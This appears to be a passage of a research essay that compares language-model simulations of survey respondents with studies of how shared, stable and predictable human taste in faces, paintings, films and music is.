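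Of the 61.2 points, 54.8 are person-by-item signal and only 6.4 are person signal, so people differ far more in how they respond to particular questions than in how high they answer overall. The model recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. A participant's own earlier answer recovered 58 percent of the person-by-item signal and missed the rest because it is itself noisy.

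Only a perfect predictor could reach the 61.2 percent ceiling. Using a participant's earlier answer as the prediction would give a de-meaned R² of about 37 percent, the square of 0.612. That is probably the better comparison for the model's 5.28 percent, and the gap is still very large.

"Stable" here means stable for about a month. Some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make a passing reaction look like a lasting one. The Megastudy estimate is much less certain because participants answered each question only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to assume the same stable share. On that assumption, the model recovered 9.0 percent of the person-by-item signal. If only 30 percent of the variance were stable, it would have recovered about a quarter.

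### Policy questions and the others

The result most relevant to taste comes from dividing the Twin-2K-500 questions into three sets. The first two sets come from a task in which participants gave their own support for ten policies and then estimated what percentage of the public supported each. The third set contains the remaining 29 items, which came from other tasks. Each figure in the table is a percentage of the variance in deviations within its set.

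| Questions | Stable person-by-item signal | Recovered by the model | Recovered by an earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Estimated public support for the same ten | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Remaining 29 items | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

On policy questions, the model recovered roughly a quarter of the stable signal particular to each person. On the 29 other questions it recovered less than one percent, though these had nearly as much stable signal. The participants, the model and the records used to build the personas were the same for both sets of questions. Success at simulating political opinions therefore did not carry over even to other questions in the same survey.

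The 29 items are not ratings of aesthetic taste. The appendix to the reanalysis doesn't list them individually, but they must come from the tasks that Toubia and colleagues repeated. Apart from the policy task and the product prices, those tasks are all experiments on judgment. Participants rated the risks and benefits of things such as bicycles, judged whether a decision had been correct after learning how it turned out, and estimated how likely it was that a woman named Linda was a bank teller. They did not rate any songs, pictures, stories or jokes in the repeated tasks.

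Ahn and colleagues say that their comparison can't decide between two possible explanations for the contrast. The personas may lack the relevant information, since a record that includes party, ideology and religion is obviously relevant to policies but much less so to Linda. Or the personas may include the information and the model may fail to use it. If the first explanation is right, a persona with the right facts about a reader might work well for stories, but if the second is right, more facts would help less.

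Other analyses suggest that both are partly true. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, an ordinary statistical model, to the records behind the personas. It reached a de-meaned R² of 15.35 percent in Twin-2K-500, about three times the language model's score, and 9.00 percent in the Megastudy, about twice. The records therefore contained information that the language model didn't turn into correct predictions. However, the regression was fitted to other participants' answers to the same question, which showed which facts mattered for that question, while the language model had to predict without those answers.

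Using a different statistical method, Peng and colleagues found that the records contain limited information. Even after training on 650 participants' answers on an outcome, the method's predictions correlated less than 0.29 with other participants' answers. The twins, without any answers on the outcome, did as well as the method did after training on about 180 people. This is the twins' best result in the Megastudy. A language model can therefore save a researcher a fair amount of data collection, although its predictions are weak.

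The contrast also doesn't show that political questions are easy in general, since correlations in the Megastudy were lower for political outcomes than for others. They were higher for outcomes related to personality, about which the records contained hundreds of answers. A twin may instead do well when its persona is relevant to the question, whatever its subject.

Zhang and Ma tested this more directly by varying the information in the personas that models used to predict answers to a personality questionnaire. The models did best with the full record, nearly as well with only the most relevant measures, and clearly worse with demographic facts alone.

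### More detail, other models and more training

In the Megastudy, adding detail to the persona improved predictions from a very low starting point. With GPT-4.1 in its most consistent setting, Ahn and colleagues found a de-meaned R² of 0.10 percent with no personal information, 2.19 percent with demographic facts and 4.44 percent with the full record. A short summary of the participant's psychological test results gave 2.50 percent, hardly more than demographic facts.

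Changing the model didn't help. With the full record, GPT-5 scored 2.19 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 2.81 percent and DeepSeek 3.44 percent, all below the older GPT-4.1. The models Zhang and Ma tested on Twin-2K-500, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, were 67.8 to 72.0 percent accurate, no real improvement on the original twins. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so a large recent improvement is possible, though Park and colleagues found none when they switched to a much newer model.

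Another approach is fine-tuning, which here means training an existing model further on people's real answers. In the Megastudy, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 raised the spread of its answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. However, its recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.31 percentage points of the variance to 1.71. The twins now differed from one another almost as much as real people do, but they were less like the particular people they represented. The average error in the item means also rose, from 8.6 to 20.3 points.

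A fine-tuned model for Twin-2K-500 lost even more of the person-by-item signal, which fell from 5.67 points to 0.52. These were only two attempts, and a better method might succeed. Peng and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned model followed instructions less well, which may explain some of the loss.

Fine-tuning can also seem to work when it doesn't. In SocSci210, one fine-tuned model had a de-meaned R² of 7.57 percent on the 170 experiments used in its training, but only 0.73 percent on 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning scored 1.77 percent on the new experiments. A company that demonstrates its simulation on stories similar to those in the training data could get a similarly misleading result.

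### The Megastudy's closest approaches to taste

Peng and colleagues list creativity, storytelling and luxury goods among the subjects of the 19 studies. The study closest to aesthetic preference is about apartment interiors. It used the Consumer Minimalism Scale, a questionnaire that measures how much people like sparse rooms with few possessions. Human participants with high scores tended to prefer minimalist interiors, and the twins showed the same relationship.

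This limited success shows that simulated minimalists prefer minimalist rooms, as real ones do, but not that each twin chose the rooms its own counterpart liked. The twins also had a large hint, because the original Twin-2K-500 survey already included the minimalism scale. A persona that records someone's fondness for minimalist rooms is a good basis for predicting whether they will prefer a minimalist apartment to one that isn't, but it would be less help in predicting which of two minimalist rooms they will prefer.

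In another study, participants and twins rated the creativity of ideas. The twins gave ideas lower ratings when the source was human, which Peng and colleagues attribute to a bias in the model itself. In a study of luxury goods, a digital certificate of authenticity made people value a product more but had no effect on the twins' ratings. In both studies, the twins responded incorrectly to the context of the thing being judged, such as who made it or what came with it.

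In the Megastudy, correlations were lower for outcomes that involved a positive or negative evaluation, and for those where one answer was more socially desirable than another. Ratings of stories and songs are evaluations, and people may want to seem to have good taste. This is at most a hint that correlations would also be lower for taste, because most of the 164 outcomes had nothing to do with art.

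### When averages are enough

Ahn and colleagues accept that many uses of simulation need only averages, and the results look much better by that standard. Across the 133 Megastudy questions they analyzed, the model's averages had a correlation of 0.774 with the human averages.

A high correlation between the twins' averages and the human averages doesn't make each average accurate. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average for an outcome was typically 0.35 standard deviations away from the human average, with a statistically significant difference for 105 of the 164 outcomes. They calculate that this is about as accurate as averaging the answers of ten real people. That may be good enough for a quick first look at a question, but it is a poor substitute when a decision justifies asking a hundred people. Adding more twins won't help, because they share the same error.

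The correlation of 0.774 also comes from questions on very different subjects, from hiring algorithms to privacy. Some questions get much higher answers than others, and a model can predict many of these differences from general knowledge. A studio choosing among stories faces a narrower problem because its editors have already rejected the worst submissions. The average ratings of the remaining stories may be close together, so small errors in the predicted averages could put them in the wrong order.

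## Reasons to expect the results to carry over to taste, and reasons to doubt it

Almost none of the evidence so far comes from people responding to songs, pictures, stories or jokes, so we have to reason from what researchers know about taste, opinions and how language models learn. Some of these arguments give us reason to expect the survey results to carry over to taste, and others give us reason to doubt it. Each argument could be tested, because we could observe something that would count against it.

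### Taste and social position

In *Distinction*, the sociologist Bourdieu (1984) argued from French surveys that people's preferences in literature, painting and music depend closely on their education and, to a lesser extent, their social origin. He saw a similar division in food, with poorer people favoring cheap, filling meals and richer people caring more about presentation. "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier", he wrote, meaning that people who call something beautiful or vulgar also reveal their own social position. Elsewhere, he describes taste as a practical sense of which goods and activities suit someone in a given position.

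If social position shapes taste, a persona that describes social position should contain information about taste. A model could use education to predict someone's response to a novel, much as it uses party and religion to predict a vote. Bourdieu wrote that working-class theater audiences reject formal experiments that keep them from identifying with the characters, so a model should predict a lower rating for an experimental play when the persona has little schooling.

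However, as Weininger (2009) notes, *Distinction* uses French data from the 1960s and 1970s and is about the relation between classes and groups with a shared lifestyle. A large difference between groups can leave most individual differences unexplained. Suppose that 60 percent of graduates and 30 percent of an equal number of non-graduates enjoy an experimental novel. Someone who guesses that every reader dislikes it will be right 55 percent of the time. Knowing who has a degree raises this only to 65 percent.

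If education and background hardly improved predictions of people's ratings even in an ordinary statistical model fitted to real ratings, that would seriously weaken the argument from social position. If they improved the statistical model's predictions but not the language model's, Bourdieu could still be right, because the language model would have failed to use the information.

### What people write about books, music and films

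People write at length about what they read, hear and watch, and they often mention their other likes and dislikes. A model trained on this writing has seen many examples of who enjoys what, so it might predict how a new person would respond to a new work. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about sarcasm, which a model might recognize because its training text contained many examples. But the paper also describes a study in which GPT-4 roughly matched people at judging sentiment and political stance in text, yet struggled with sarcasm. Recognizing from a review that its writer loved a film is also much easier than predicting whether somebody who has written nothing will love it.

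People who write criticism also tend to care more about art than most of its audience does. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, described a similar problem in politics. He estimated that the most politically sophisticated 6 percent of American voters made up more than 15 percent of the audience at a typical rally, and he thought that informed observers often mistake a small, articulate minority for "the public".

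Something similar may happen when people rate films. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) suggests that people who rate many films in one sitting, long after watching them, remember their favorites and forget many of the films they disliked. Argyle and colleagues' method of weighting backstories would not correct for this. It can compensate if too many of the people who write are young men, but not if the young men who write about films care more about them than other young men do.

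A defender of simulation can reply that people who write about politics are also unusually engaged, yet models still predict many average opinions well. The objection about enthusiasts would be weak if predictions were as accurate for casual viewers as for regular reviewers. The training-text argument would look weak if a model did well on famous works but badly on unreleased ones, because the model would probably have learned the famous works' reputations rather than how people's tastes differ.

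### Inferring a person from clues

Language models can also infer unstated facts about a person from clues, such as the remarks in Park and colleagues' interviews. If this ability is general, it should work equally well for predicting the person's views on taxes and their opinion of a comic novel.

If a model simulated the same people from the same records much better on some topics than on others, that would count against a general ability to simulate people. Ahn and colleagues found such a difference between policy questions and the other items in Twin-2K-500. The ability could still be general if the records lacked clues about the other items, but a persona good enough for an opinion survey might then be a poor one for taste.

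### Whether one preference predicts another

People's political opinions tend to be correlated, so a persona that contains a few of them helps a model predict the rest. Knowing that someone likes one song may not help much in predicting whether they will like another. If so, success with political opinions gives us no reason to expect success with songs.

Converse called the connection between opinions "constraint" and defined it as how well we can predict a person's other attitudes from one we already know. Someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the US public pension system, is probably conservative and probably also opposes steeply progressive income taxes. But Converse found that constraint was much stronger among politicians than among the public. The table gives the average strength of association between answers in 1958, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

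| Association between | Candidates for Congress | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, put a figure on how much of an opinion other opinions can predict. They used 13 policy questions that Americans answered in January 2014, and that 513 of them answered again in late February. In their model, the opinion that person i expresses on question j at time t is a sum of three terms:

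opinion(i, j, t) = b(j) · θ(i) + ν(i, j) + ε(i, j, t)

Here θ is the person's position on a single ideological dimension, and b is how strongly the person's answer to the question depends on that position. ν is the part of their stable view on the question that ideology doesn't explain, and ε is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

On average, ideology accounted for 14 percent of the variation between people, stable views specific to one question for 42 percent, and instability for 45 percent. On marijuana, for example, people had fairly stable views that their other opinions barely predicted. Adding a second ideological dimension raised ideology's share to 24 percent. Most of the stable differences between people on particular political questions are therefore hard to predict from their general outlook, as we might expect of taste. Among state legislators, ideology explained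 55 percent of the variation, compared with 15 percent among citizens on the same issues.

Film ratings allow a rough comparison. Koren describes part of the winning entry in a contest to predict how many stars, from one to five, Netflix customers gave to films. His baseline combines a film's average rating with the customer's tendency to rate high or low, and ignores which kinds of film the customer likes. An elaborate version, which also allowed for changes over time and for how many films a person rated that day, had a typical error of 0.9278 stars, compared with 0.9514 for Netflix's own recommendation system.

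The winning entry, which also used patterns in which films people liked, had an error of 0.8563, compared with 1.0533 for predicting each film's average, according to lecture slides by Althoff (2021). Measured by squared error, general rating habits and changes over time explain about 22 percent of the variation between people's ratings of the same film, and preferences for particular films explain another 12 percent. The 12 percent becomes 16 percent if the baseline ignores how many films people rated that day.

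This is close to the 14 percent that Lauderdale and colleagues found for ideology. The comparison is loose, because Netflix customers chose which films to watch and the contest supplied about 100 million ratings to learn from. Still, the argument from constraint holds only if tastes are much less connected than opinions, and the film ratings are evidence against that. The argument is more convincing for votes, which mostly follow party.

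Tastes and opinions may also be connected for the same reason. Converse thought that constraint came mostly from society and had little to do with logic. People encounter opinions in packages and learn "what goes with what", often without learning why. He gives the example of the Shakers, a celibate religious community that dressed plainly and shared property. Visitors who know the Amish expect the Shakers to distrust technology, but the Shakers prized labor-saving inventions and built an early washing machine.

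Coppock and Green (2022) found that even among political elites, whose opinions do go together, a change in one opinion did not lead to changes in others. They suggest that elites may hold consistent opinions because people criticize them for inconsistency. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup, 2022) also questions the common assumption that people's opinions fit together because of principled reasoning rather than social pressure. If social pressure largely explains which political opinions go together, tastes in bands, clothes and films could become linked in much the same way, and a model could learn both patterns from text.

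### Whether opinions are more stable than tastes

Another reason to doubt that the results carry over is that tastes change with our mood, but many opinions don't last either. Converse found that when Americans answered the same policy question about two years apart, only about 65% were on the same side both times, and 50% would have been by chance. Party loyalty was far more stable.

Converse had answers from three interviews with the same people. If opinions had changed gradually, the second interview should have predicted the third better than the first did, but it generally did no better. This pattern fits a population in which some people never change their opinion and everyone else answers at random. The fit was almost perfect for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, on which less than 20 percent of the electorate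 had a real opinion. Other questions fit somewhat less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds.

Researchers still disagree about what this instability means. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, attributed it to measurement error in single questions and found stable preferences when they averaged many questions on the same broad issue. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, replied that averaging reduces random variation whatever its cause. In a survey that interviewed the same people in 1972 and 1976, averaging four economic questions instead of using one raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61. But the correlation was 0.88 among people who knew where the presidential candidates stood on all four issues and 0.36 among those who didn't know on any of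 them, whereas measurement error from bad questions should have affected both groups. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

Other studies suggest that survey answers are less unstable. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* reports surprisingly stable preferences in surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, and an increase in ideological thinking, so Converse's figures may be out of date. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* attributes 23 percent of the variation in answers to random error, about half the share that Lauderdale and colleagues attribute to instability.

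These estimates are too far apart to assume that taste is less stable than opinion. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to ask the same people both kinds of question twice, with the same interval between them. They would also need to avoid comparing a single song rating with an average of several political questions, since averaging alone makes answers look more stable.

### Pictures, melodies and words

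A survey question consists entirely of words, so the model receives the same question as the respondent. If a model can't process sound, it has to judge a song by its title, lyrics or a description, and these may leave out what people respond to. Success at simulating survey answers would then be weak evidence that the model can simulate musical taste.

This objection doesn't apply to written stories and jokes, and many models now accept pictures as input. It would be much weaker if models predicted individual responses to pictures and recordings as well as they predicted responses to stories. Researchers could also replace the pictures with written descriptions. If a model's accuracy stayed the same, that would show it could make those predictions from the descriptions alone.

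People may be unable to explain why they like a work, even one made of words, in which case an interview would miss much of their taste. Bourdieu's account gives some support to both sides. He says that what people can see in a work depends on the words and concepts they have for it. But he also says that they learn to recognize styles through contact with art, much as they learn to recognize faces, and that even professional valuers rarely state their criteria.

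Converse faced a similar objection from critics who thought that less educated people had well-organized opinions but lacked the words to describe them. He answered it by checking whether their specific opinions correlated, which did not require them to explain anything. A persona can likewise avoid the problem by listing works the person has already rated. The methods in the Netflix contest did not need anyone to explain a rating. If people's descriptions of their taste predicted their ratings as well as a list of rated works did, we could stop worrying about what they can't put into words.

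### Feelings in the body

People sometimes feel beauty physically. If these feelings help determine what people find beautiful, and writing conveys them poorly, then a model trained mainly on text lacks information it needs to predict aesthetic responses.

Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) tested part of this argument in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*. In an earlier study, 511 people had rated the beauty of photographs and reported where in the body they felt something. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash similar questions about the same 347 photographs. People reported stronger sensations in the upper abdomen for photographs they found more beautiful, and beauty had no significant association with sensations in any other part of the body. The models mostly failed to reproduce this pattern. In their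 answers, beauty tended instead to be associated with weaker sensations in the hands and feet.

The method may have exaggerated the difference, since people clicked on a picture of a body while the models gave a number for each of seven body parts. Training may also make models less likely to report sensations. Abe and colleagues cite a principle Anthropic has used in training, which favors answers that don't imply having a body.

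Despite this, the models came close to people's average beauty ratings. The best-fitting line was

model rating = 0.97 × human rating + 1.36

so a photograph that people rated 5 out of 9 would get about 6.2 from the models. The ratings were too high, but by nearly the same amount for every photograph. Even with this error, the models' average was closer to the human average than a typical person's rating was. A model can therefore predict average ratings fairly well without giving humanlike reports of bodily feeling.

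Abe and colleagues gave the models no personas, and they say their results don't rule out predicting individual ratings. If people differ in lasting bodily reactions that a persona doesn't reveal, a model's ability to predict their taste would be limited. If the reactions vary from day to day, they are part of the noise that no simulation could predict. One could test the argument by checking whether adding bodily recordings, such as heart rate, to a person's past ratings improves predictions of their later ratings. If it didn't, there would be little reason to think that missing bodily information limits the models' predictions.

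### What each side predicts

Both sides can accept that models will often predict a work's average rating, so evidence that they do can't settle the disagreement. The two sides disagree about how well models will predict how each person's rating differs from that average, compared with how well the person's own earlier ratings predict it.

| Test | If the survey results carry over | If they don't |
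|---|---|---|
| Add social background and political opinions to the persona | Predictions improve about as much for taste as for opinions | Predictions improve for opinions but hardly for taste |
| Use unreleased works instead of famous ones | Similar accuracy | Much lower accuracy |
| Compare stories, pictures and music | Similar accuracy for all three | Best for stories, worst for music |
| Replace past ratings with the person's description of their taste | Similar accuracy | Lower accuracy |

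Researchers could also apply Lauderdale and colleagues' method to taste by having people rate the same songs twice. If a person's other ratings explained much less than the 14 to 24 percent found for political opinions, the argument from constraint would hold for songs after all.

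## How shared, stable and predictable human taste is

A model's accuracy at predicting taste should be judged against how predictable taste is. A story's average rating is a poor guide to any one reader's rating if readers rarely agree, and nobody can exactly predict a rating that changes from week to week. Psychologists have had people rate the same things twice to measure how much they agree with each other and how stable each person's ratings are.

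### Why one round of ratings is not enough

Most psychologists who studied facial attractiveness used to write that people largely agree about who is attractive. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, argued that they had misread their main statistic, Cronbach's alpha. Applied to ratings, alpha estimates how closely one group's average ratings would match those of another group of the same size. If raters use the scale equally widely, then

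alpha = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

where k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between two of them. With 80 raters whose ratings correlate at only 0.10, alpha is 8 / 8.9, or 0.90. The averages are very reliable even though the raters barely agree.

The correlation between two raters, typically 0.3 to 0.5 for faces, doesn't show how much of their taste is shared either, since two people may disagree because their tastes differ or because they rate carelessly. Only a second round of ratings from the same people can distinguish these cases. Hönekopp imagines raters whose ratings correlate 0.40 with each other's. If their own ratings also correlated 0.40 from one week to the next, everything stable in them would be shared, and the rest would be noise. If their own ratings correlated 0.80, about half of what was stable would be private to each rater.

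### The beholder index

Hönekopp defines shared taste as the standards that make two people agree to some extent, and private taste as the standards that make one person disagree with shared taste in a repeatable way. In the first of three experiments, 31 people rated photographs of 77 faces from 1 (not attractive) to 7 (very attractive). A week later, they rated the same faces in a new order. Hönekopp then split the variance of the ratings into parts, the largest of which are these.

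| Source of variation | What it reflects | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Shared taste | 0.7207 |
| Rater and face in combination | A rater's lasting preference for particular faces | 0.6944 |
| Rater | A rater's lasting tendency to give high or low ratings | 0.2671 |
| Rater and session in combination | Change in a rater's general level between sessions | 0.0518 |
| Error | Everything else that did not repeat | 0.3871 |

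The second row is the person-by-item signal from Ahn and colleagues' reanalysis of digital twins, and the third is the person signal.

The beholder index is the private part of stable taste, divided by the private and shared parts together. One version counts only preferences for particular faces as private:

b₁ = 0.6944 / (0.6944 + 0.7207) = 0.49

The other version also counts the rater's general level:

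b₂ = (0.6944 + 0.2671) / (0.6944 + 0.2671 + 0.7207) = 0.57

On either version, private and shared taste contributed about equally.

Which version to use depends on why some people give low ratings to everyone. They may only be using the numbers differently, or they may find the faces less attractive. Hönekopp tested this in the third experiment by timing how long 100 students looked at each face. Students looked longer at faces with high average ratings, and those who gave higher ratings overall also tended to look longer (correlations from 0.23 to 0.31). A person's overall rating level therefore reflects real liking at least in part, so b₁ somewhat understates private taste. For a studio, a harsh rater may be a reader who would buy few stories of any kind.

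### Paintings, buildings and landscapes

*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) applied the same method to abstract paintings. Ninety-five women rated 100 paintings and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. The beholder indices shown beside Hönekopp's in the table come from the half who rated according to their own taste, while the correlations between raters in the last two rows cover all 95 women.

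| What people rated | Correlation between two raters | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Hönekopp's first experiment | 0.39–0.40 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Faces, ethnically mixed faces and raters | 0.31–0.34 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Faces, 100 students | 0.42–0.43 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Faces, Leder and colleagues | 0.48–0.58 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Abstract paintings, Leder and colleagues | 0.19–0.21 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Private taste made up about three quarters of stable taste in abstract paintings. The women agreed with one another much less about paintings than about faces, but their own ratings were nearly as consistent over the week, with correlations of 0.71 for paintings and 0.80 for faces. Low agreement therefore doesn't mean that people answer at random.

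Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, found a similar contrast among other kinds of pictures. People agreed most about faces and natural landscapes, and much less about artworks and building interiors and exteriors. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors. They agreed significantly more about the landscapes, although each person's own judgments were equally consistent for both.

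According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), the participants rated pictures and could also press keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen longer, which measured how much effort they would make to go on seeing it. Faces again produced the most agreement, followed by landscapes, so the contrast doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale.

The institute overstates the disagreement when it adds that one person's favorite artwork was likely to be another's least favorite. Even if two people's tastes were unrelated, one person's favorite would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the other's ranking. Leder and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.20 for abstract paintings, so one person's favorite will land somewhat above the middle of another's ranking more often than not.

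Vessel suggests that people agree about faces and landscapes because judging them has consequences in daily life, whereas judging art usually doesn't. This is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it. If it is right, the average response to a face should be easier for a model to predict than the average response to a painting, and stories and songs would probably be closer to paintings in this respect.

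Leder and colleagues also tested whether people know what others like by telling the other half of the women to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as people in general would. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for paintings. For paintings, b₁ was still 0.68, so the women disagreed in stable ways even about what other people would like. A model that accurately predicted an abstract painting's average rating would be doing something that people find difficult.

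### How the choice of works changes the result

The beholder index depends heavily on which works the researchers choose. Hönekopp shows this by splitting each experiment's faces by average rating into two sets, one with the middle half and the other with the highest and lowest quarters. The results below are averages over the three experiments.

| Faces | Shared variance | Private variance | b₁ |
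|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Highest and lowest quarters | 1.26 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

Private taste hardly changed, but the differences between the faces' average ratings did, and shared taste can explain only those differences. Hönekopp compares this with judging two handsome film stars. Almost everyone rates both highly, yet many people have a lasting preference for one of them.

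A studio's shortlist probably resembles the middle half, because the worst stories have already been removed. If so, most of the stable differences in readers' ratings of the shortlist would reflect private rather than shared taste, even if readers largely agree about stories in general.

How much people agree also depends on the question and the available answers. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that shared variance exceeded private variance when people judged how masculine a face looked, but private variance was greater when they judged how trustworthy it looked. Yes-or-no answers also produced more shared variance. A study that asks whether readers like a story may therefore find more agreement than one that asks for a rating from 1 to 10, even if the readers and stories are the same.

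### How well people repeat themselves

The table shows how closely people's judgments matched when they repeated them. Most of the numbers are for pictures, and none are for music, humor or books. The row for geometric shapes comes from an experiment by McManus, Cook and Hunt (2010), which *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* (Pugach, Leder and Graham, 2017) reviews.

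| What people judged | Interval | Response | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Hönekopp | 1 week | Rating, 1–7 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Faces, Leder and colleagues | 1 week | Rating, 1–7 | 0.80 |
| Abstract paintings, Leder and colleagues | 1 week | Rating, 1–7 | 0.71 |
| Geometric shapes, nine adults | About 5 months | Preference | 0.6–0.7 |
| Paintings and photographs, Pugach and colleagues | 2 weeks | Ranking of eight | 0.27 |
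| Survey items, deviations only | About 4 weeks | Various | 0.612 |

Pugach and colleagues conclude that human taste is rather unstable at every age, and they seem to have found far less stability than anyone else. They had 76 people aged 3 to 99 rank four sets of eight pictures, which were painted and photographed landscapes and portraits, and then rank them again two weeks later. Pictures moved an average of 1.44 places, while ranking at random each time would have moved them 2.63. Undergraduates were the most consistent, with an average move of 1.07 places, compared with 2.06 for children aged 3 to 6 and 1.69 for a group with an average age of 74.

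However, the correlation of 0.27 that Pugach and colleagues report is hard to reconcile with these movements. If most changes are small and few are large, an average move of 1.44 places among eight pictures corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. They regard the correlation as the less exact measure but don't explain the gap. The movements are probably the better guide, and by that measure the result is close to those of the other experiments. The sample also included many young children and elderly people, who repeated their rankings less consistently.

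Earlier experiments that Pugach and colleagues describe suggest that people don't repeat judgments only because they remember making them. People with dementia were about as consistent in their preferences among paintings and other pictures as healthy people of the same age, although Alzheimer's patients remembered the pictures much less well. In Pugach and colleagues' own study, participants with better memories were somewhat more consistent, but not when they judged painted portraits.

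### Comparing ratings with survey answers

The correlations for faces and paintings aren't directly comparable with the survey figure because they include shared taste. Someone who rates every face as the average person does will give consistent ratings when asked again, even without any private taste. The survey figure leaves out the average answer to each question, so it measures only how people differ from one another.

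We can put the ratings on the same footing by leaving shared variance out of the calculation. For Hönekopp's first experiment, the stable share of people's deviations is

(0.6944 + 0.2671) / (0.6944 + 0.2671 + 0.0518 + 0.3871) = 0.69

For the women in Leder and colleagues' experiment who followed their own taste, the same calculation gives 0.65 for faces and 0.71 for paintings. The table further breaks down the variance of the deviations, in percentages.

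| | Person-by-item signal | Person signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey items, Twin-2K-500 | 54.8 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| Faces, Hönekopp's first experiment | 49.6 | 19.1 | 31.3 |
| Faces, Leder and colleagues | 46.8 | 18.0 | 35.2 |
| Abstract paintings, Leder and colleagues | 55.7 | 15.8 | 28.5 |

People's private taste in abstract paintings was at least as repeatable as their answers to survey items. The part of a person's responses specific to a single painting or question was nearly the same size for paintings and surveys. The part consistent across a person's responses was larger for paintings, perhaps because people answered the same question about every painting, so a tendency to rate generously affected all hundred ratings.

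People rated the pictures again after one week rather than about four, which gives the pictures an advantage in this comparison. Their ratings would probably have been less consistent after a longer interval, though the nine adults who judged geometric shapes were still fairly consistent after five months. Taste in pictures therefore seems about as stable as survey answers over a few weeks, but we can't conclude that it is more stable. This may not be true of jokes, which may lose much of their effect once people have heard them.

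### The limit that inconsistent ratings set

This noise matters to companies that recommend films, because they judge their systems by how closely the predictions match customers' ratings. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* measured how inconsistent users of a commercial film site were in their ratings, and calls the lowest error that any system could achieve the "magic barrier". A system whose error appears to fall below the barrier has probably fitted random variation in one set of ratings, and would do worse on a new set from the same people.

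Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, had people rate films more than once. The typical difference between two ratings of the same film by the same person, measured as a root mean square, was between 0.557 and 0.8156 stars. This overstates the limit for a recommender, since both ratings contain noise. Let σ be the typical noise in one rating. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the typical difference is √2 · σ. A perfect system would predict the stable part of the rating exactly and miss only by σ, which is

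0.557 / √2 = 0.39 to 0.8156 / √2 = 0.58 stars

The winning entry in the Netflix contest had a typical error of about 0.86 stars, which is probably too large to be explained by noise alone. Ratings in that contest typically differed from the film's average by 1.0533 stars. On these figures, noise would account for 14 to 30 percent of the variance around the film averages, and the other 70 to 86 percent would be stable. The winning entry explained about 34 percent of the total variance. This calculation is approximate and combines two different groups of people, but it suggests that film ratings contain much stable private taste that the winning entry failed to predict, even with 100 million ratings.

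In another paper, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) asked people to rate films a second time and used the new ratings to remove noise from the data, which made recommendations significantly more accurate. The same approach might help with a digital twin. If a persona includes a reader's past ratings, some of them will reflect the reader's mood at the time, and a model that treats every rating as evidence of lasting taste will infer some preferences the reader doesn't have.

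### Predicting taste from personality

People's tastes could be stable and still be hard to predict from the facts in an ordinary persona. *Can personality traits predict musical style preferences?* (Schäfer and Mehlhorn, 2017) combined the results of earlier studies of music, covering 30 pairings of six traits with five groups of musical styles. The traits were sensation seeking and the "Big Five" (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The groups of styles were mellow, unpretentious, sophisticated, intense and contemporary.

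The 30 correlations averaged 0.058 in size, and only six reached 0.1. The largest were for openness to experience, which correlated weakly with three of the groups. A correlation of 0.058 explains about a third of one percent of the differences between people. If we had to guess which of two people likes a style more, knowing such a trait would raise our chance of being right from 50 to about 52 percent. Even six unrelated traits with correlations of this size would together explain only 2 percent of the differences.

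*Individual differences in musical taste* cites earlier studies that found stronger links, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.25 between personality and liking for broad groups of styles. These would explain between 1 and 6 percent of the differences in liking. Averaging across studies can hide a real relationship if some of them measured taste badly, for example by asking about genres that mean different things to different people.

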